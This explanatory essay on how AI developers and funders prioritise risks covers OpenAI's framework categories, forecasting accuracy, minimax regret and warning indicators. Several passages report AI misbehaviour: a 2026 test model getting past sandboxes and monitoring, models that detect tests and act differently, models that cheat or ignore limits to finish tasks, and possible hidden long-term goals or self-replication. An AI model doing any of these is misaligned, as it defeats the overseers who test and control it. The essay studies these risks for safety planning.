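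OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails. With the same 15-minute detection time and an immediate decision, the September run would have ended in under 16 minutes instead of about two and three quarter hours. The 35 seconds do not include detection time, so a model that hides its activity could still run for much longer.

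These measures protect against replication by OpenAI's unreleased models, even though replication remains a research category. Whatever its motive, an AI cannot copy itself to computers it cannot reach. The measures do not protect against the small downloadable models that worried Zhou and Freeman.

### Whether OpenAI has changed its categories

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no new list of tracked categories is known to have appeared by early December. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to formalize such practices.

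OpenAI had already brought both concerns back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This separate document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The highest of its three levels for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand despite active attempts to stop it, which is close to autonomous replication.

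The law has made OpenAI assess persuasion again, but the company has not reversed its own judgement about how important it is. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no levels for it. The company still thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Most of its levels for loss of control are exploratory too. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

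### Did the rule direct effort to the right dangers?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. Because OpenAI tracked that capability, it had tests for it and a written commitment to stronger safeguards, and it had paused work on Astra while it investigated. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not seem to have done so.

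The rule worked less well for the behaviour of the agents themselves. In 2025 OpenAI had warned that a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and that this could weaken OpenAI's defences against every other risk. That fairly accurately describes what went wrong in July 2026. But OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, and its strictest requirements for a High model applied to release or large-scale internal use, whereas the harm came during testing.

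A different list might not have prevented this. OpenAI left the July model unmonitored because it misjudged the model's abilities. Any rule that depends on measured capability can fail the same way, especially if models detect tests and behave differently in them. Protections that apply to every powerful model, such as training without internet access, depend less on choosing the right category in advance.

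It is also hard to tell how much of OpenAI's effort the categories directed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. It has not published how it divides staff and computing power among the categories, so outsiders can compare its stated priorities with events but not with its use of resources.

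The record so far is also biased in the rule's favour. Twenty months are enough for a cyberattack to expose a weak safeguard, but a harm that takes ten years to build up would still look minor. So the absence of a persuasion disaster is weak evidence that OpenAI was right to remove persuasion. It would be better evidence to measure repeatedly how much chatbots change people's beliefs in ordinary use, and whether those changes last.

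## Planning when no scenario can be ruled out

Anyone who sets a danger aside because its scenario looks unlikely is relying on a forecast. AI forecasts have often been useful about a year ahead, but several events that forecasters thought very unlikely have since happened.

### How well people have forecast AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly.

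The first two forecasts in the table are Todd's own. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
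| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which led to some of his errors. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment so far, and his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

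More evidence on low probabilities comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

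All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four. Their figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the combination only if the results had been independent. Forecasters also do not always set low probabilities too low. Many other unlikely events in the tournament did not happen, and participants overestimated progress in making hydrogen cheaply and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

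Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points.

A planner should therefore check whether a low probability could be two or three times too low, and whether that would change the decision. In the earlier worked example, the fast-takeoff concern ranked first if the probability of a fast takeoff was above about 9%. Someone who estimated 5% would work on the slow-takeoff concern instead, which would be a mistake if the right figure was 10%. If the estimate was 0.1%, even a tenfold error would not change the decision.

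Choosing better forecasters does not solve the problem. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we cannot use their record to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. A formula that extended current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters, but it never predicts a sudden jump, so its good record is not evidence that a jump won't happen.

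Forecasts of politics may be worse still. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the world in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason, but he wrongly predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario he helped write, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, which did not happen. These errors matter for ranking because several enabling scenarios, such as a race between countries or a long pause, depend on political choices as much as on technology.

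### Choosing without a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that policymakers should use estimates of AI risk at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a sound probability estimate requires either many similar past events, like the accidents that car insurers count, or a precise model, like the rules of poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

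*Minimax regret* is a way to choose between plans without giving any scenario a probability. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that scenario. The planner finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three research programmes, with the made-up payoffs in the table. The best payoff is 10 if takeoff is fast and 8 if it is slow. A programme's regret in each scenario is the best payoff minus its own.

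| Programme | Payoff if fast | Payoff if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-takeoff | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow-takeoff | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The mixed programme wins, although it is not the best one in either scenario. A funder who ranks by expected value instead needs *p*, the probability of a fast takeoff:

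fast-takeoff programme: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

slow-takeoff programme: p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

mixed programme: 6

The mixed programme has the highest expected value only if *p* is between about 29% and 50%. At 10%, the slow-takeoff programme is worth 7.3, so choosing the mixed one gives up 1.3 in expected value. The funder can think of this loss as an insurance premium, because if the true probability were 60%, the slow-takeoff programme would be worth only 3.8 and the mixed one would still be worth 6.

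These equations also show that nobody can avoid probabilities completely. A funder who picks the slow-takeoff programme without stating a probability is acting as though a fast takeoff had a probability below 29%, unless they have another reason for the choice.

The mixed programme does well partly because its payoffs assume diminishing returns. If it instead produced half the results of each specialised programme, its payoff would be 5.5 if takeoff were fast and 5 if it were slow. Its largest regret would be 4.5, still the smallest of the three. But its expected value would never be higher than both of the others, and even at a 40% probability of fast takeoff, where it compares best, all three would tie at 5.2.

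A serious weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends on which scenarios the planner includes. If the planner adds a third scenario in which the slow-takeoff programme yields 30 and the other two yield nothing, the largest regret for each of those two becomes 30. The slow-takeoff programme then wins with a largest regret of 9, even if the new scenario has a one-in-a-million chance. The planner therefore needs at least a rough forecast to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

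Adding a new programme can also change which programme minimax regret selects, even if the new one isn't chosen. For example, if an emergency programme has a payoff of 16 under a fast takeoff and 0 under a slow one, the best payoff under a fast takeoff rises from 10 to 16. The mixed programme's largest regret then rises to 10, and the fast-takeoff programme is selected because its largest regret is only 6, although the payoffs of the original three programmes haven't changed. Minimax regret is therefore most useful as a check on a decision that depends heavily on one doubtful probability.

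### Spreading work, or starting from one scenario

Anthropic has planned for several scenarios, though less formally. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a range of research meant to be useful whether making AI safe turns out to be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. The company aimed both to make AI safer and to get better at judging how safe it is.

Good safety tests are useful in all three cases. If safety is easy, they can show that existing methods work. If it is moderately hard, they can reveal the faults that still need fixing. If it is nearly impossible, they may be the only way to convince other developers to stop. Testing is therefore a better hedge than a method that works only if safety is easy.

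One critic objected that the right actions if safety is easy can be the wrong ones if it is hard. Training ever more capable models, for example, is fairly harmless in the first case but may be disastrous in the second. A company can spread its research across scenarios, but that does not spread the risk of deciding whether to train a model, because it has to choose one or the other. Anthropic also sorted its scenarios by how hard safety is, so its approach gives no particular protection against being wrong about takeoff speed or about who will lead.

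In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed starting from one scenario instead, an approach he called *nearcasting*. The planner assumes that somebody builds transformative AI soon, with methods like today's and in a world much like today's, and works out what the people involved should do. The planner can then ask which conclusions would change if the real situation turned out differently.

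Nearcasting makes planning concrete, because people can ask what an existing company could do with tools it already has. But the plan goes out of date when methods change. For example, a nearcast from 2022 predates reasoning models and the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced them. Like DeepMind's assumption that present methods will continue, nearcasting gives little help with AI built in a completely new way.

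### Comparing many scenarios at once

In a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke argued that AI researchers should use *scenario planning* as well as forecasting. A planner lists the main uncertainties, combines their possible values into scenarios and assesses how well each strategy would work in each scenario. For example, combining three possible dates for human-level AI with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine scenarios.

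Studying the uncertainties together can reveal things that would be missed by studying them separately. For example, most people who worry about safety would prefer human-level AI to take twenty years rather than five. But if safety is easy, they might prefer it sooner, because the benefits would also come sooner.

The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. One study of European competition law used four uncertainties with three values each and another with six, for 486 combinations. It mostly considered the uncertainties one at a time instead. A larger study had 14 uncertainties and more than 15 million combinations. It used an expert survey to narrow them to four typical scenarios, which brought back the dependence on forecasts that scenario planning was meant to reduce.

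Katzke's most useful suggestion is to identify the forecasts that matter for choosing a strategy. Planners don't need to know which scenario is coming if a strategy works in all of them, but if it works in only some, they can ask forecasters how likely those scenarios are.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, applied a similar idea to research. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now concentrates on policy and communication. They described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 research questions:

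- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- *US National Project*: the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide.
- *Light-Touch*: private companies continue with little regulation.
- *Threat of Sabotage*: rival countries hold AI back by threatening to damage each other's projects.

The most important questions were marked with the scenarios in which an answer would help. Knowing how much computing power leading models will need would help in all four scenarios. Knowing how a national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous would help mainly in the scenario where such a project exists. A researcher who cannot tell which scenario is coming has a good reason to begin with questions that matter in all of them, since that work will probably stay useful.

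Barnett and Scher favour a halt and call their other three scenarios reckless. Governments can partly choose between these scenarios, unlike fast and slow takeoff, so planning for a national race can include finding a way out of it. Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to preserve the option of a halt, which doesn't require anyone to agree now that a halt is necessary.

*Radical Optionality* gives a related reason to act before the uncertainty is gone. Governments need years to build the institutions that could oversee transformative AI, so if they wait until it exists, they will start too late.

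### Resilience, and remedies that conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the harm from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, but many of the measures they recommend should help however AI develops. These measures, which they call "no regret" policies, include hiring more technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and building early warning systems.

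They also recommend, more cautiously, policies that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. One is to encourage the open release of models, which increases competition and lets more people use AI for defence. They add that governments should be ready to change course. That is difficult with open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments should therefore apply a stricter test to policies they cannot reverse.

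In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes the same conflict as one between control and distribution. This conflict also arises over AI companies' unreleased models. The table shows how remedies such as restricting access can help in one scenario and do harm in another.

| Remedy | Where it helps | Where it may do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the strongest models | Terrorists or criminals would misuse them | A small group wants to seize power |
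| Release models openly | A few companies hold too much power | AI is hard to control or helps people make weapons |
| Pause new models but keep selling old ones | Safety research needs time | Companies race for customers before the pause ends |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Somebody tries to make a biological weapon | Little harm in any scenario |

One of Barak's fictional futures shows how a remedy for one disaster could lead to another. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The best AI is then available only to the companies that build it and to national security agencies. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, and one of them is eventually tempted to attack while it has a temporary lead.

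Conflicts like these can remove the mixed option that did well under minimax regret. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between restriction and openness is unlikely to work. If half-measures on both sides scored only 3 in each scenario instead of 6, the mixed programme's largest regret would be 7, and minimax regret would favour the fast-takeoff programme, whose largest regret would be 6.

Acting in sequence may work better than a compromise. Barak sees limits on what models will say about biological weapons as a way to gain time for stronger defences, such as early detection of new viruses and faster vaccines. Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar view of cyberattacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Restricting access might help for a while, but they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones,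 so hospitals, schools and power grid operators need to use that time to protect themselves.

Even policies that nearly everyone supports may not happen. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, although people on both sides of the debate wanted these measures.

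Spreading effort also has a drawback, because some projects need a minimum number of people. If twelve researchers split evenly across four scenarios, but each project needs six people to produce anything useful, they will achieve nothing. Two teams of six could cover two scenarios properly. A field can still spread its work widely if individuals and organisations specialise, as long as somebody checks for gaps. Barak lists some work that would help in most of his scenarios, including technical safety research, laws against AI surveillance and giving oversight bodies access to strong AI.

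### Keeping a dropped concern recoverable

Researchers who set a concern aside can make the decision reversible by writing down what would change their minds, keeping a few people on the problem and setting a date to look at it again.

A useful warning sign has to be specific enough that people will agree when it has appeared. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how hard this can be. In January its author predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous. A safety team with an equally ambiguous trigger could argue for months about whether to act.

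Barak suggests that failures unrelated to a model's task could indicate hidden misalignment. He thinks current models' failures are still related to the task. A model may cheat or ignore obvious limits to finish, but it does not pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing a long-term goal. He expects developers to notice if this changes, provided they monitor models throughout training. The table adds possible indicators for three other concerns.

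| Concern | Possible indicator | Who could see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment | A model secretly pursues a long-term goal unrelated to its task | Developers and outside evaluators |
| One project far ahead | A company's unreleased models are a year ahead of its rivals' best | The company itself |
| Gradual loss of human influence | A country drops a popular limit on AI because competition makes it too expensive | The public |
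| Emulation of a human brain | A convincing emulation of a mouse | Anyone who follows the research |

The last column matters because an indicator helps only people who can observe it. Outsiders would need audits or disclosure rules to learn about a secret lead, and developers may miss an AI's hidden goal as monitoring gets harder.

How often to check depends on how much warning an indicator gives:

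longest safe gap between reviews = warning time − time needed to get the work ready

Suppose an indicator would appear 24 months before the danger, and a small existing team could expand and finish a defence in 18. Checking for the indicator every six months would leave just enough time, while an annual check could come too late. If nobody had kept working on the problem, finding and training people might raise the 18 months to 30, and even constant monitoring would not leave enough time. The small team is therefore worth funding even if it produces few results in the meantime.

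When AI progress speeds up, there is less warning before a failure mode starts to matter. Reviews therefore need to be more frequent, and a failure mode may need more people working on it even if its probability has not changed.

Anthropic already publishes dated reviews of some of its safety work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it sets public goals and promises updates on whether it meets them. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot carry them out. One goal, set on 5 May, was due by 30 September. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts, including a prototype of how its most important work would look under extreme security.

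Anthropic judged its own success and left some details out of the public version, so this is weaker than an independent review. It also covers work that Anthropic chose to do. If a developer published a similar list of concerns it has chosen *not* to work on, with a reason, an indicator and a review date for each, outsiders could notice when a reason stopped being true.

Some concerns, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, may give no useful warning. No review schedule can protect against them, so any defence would have to come from people who had kept working on the problem all along.
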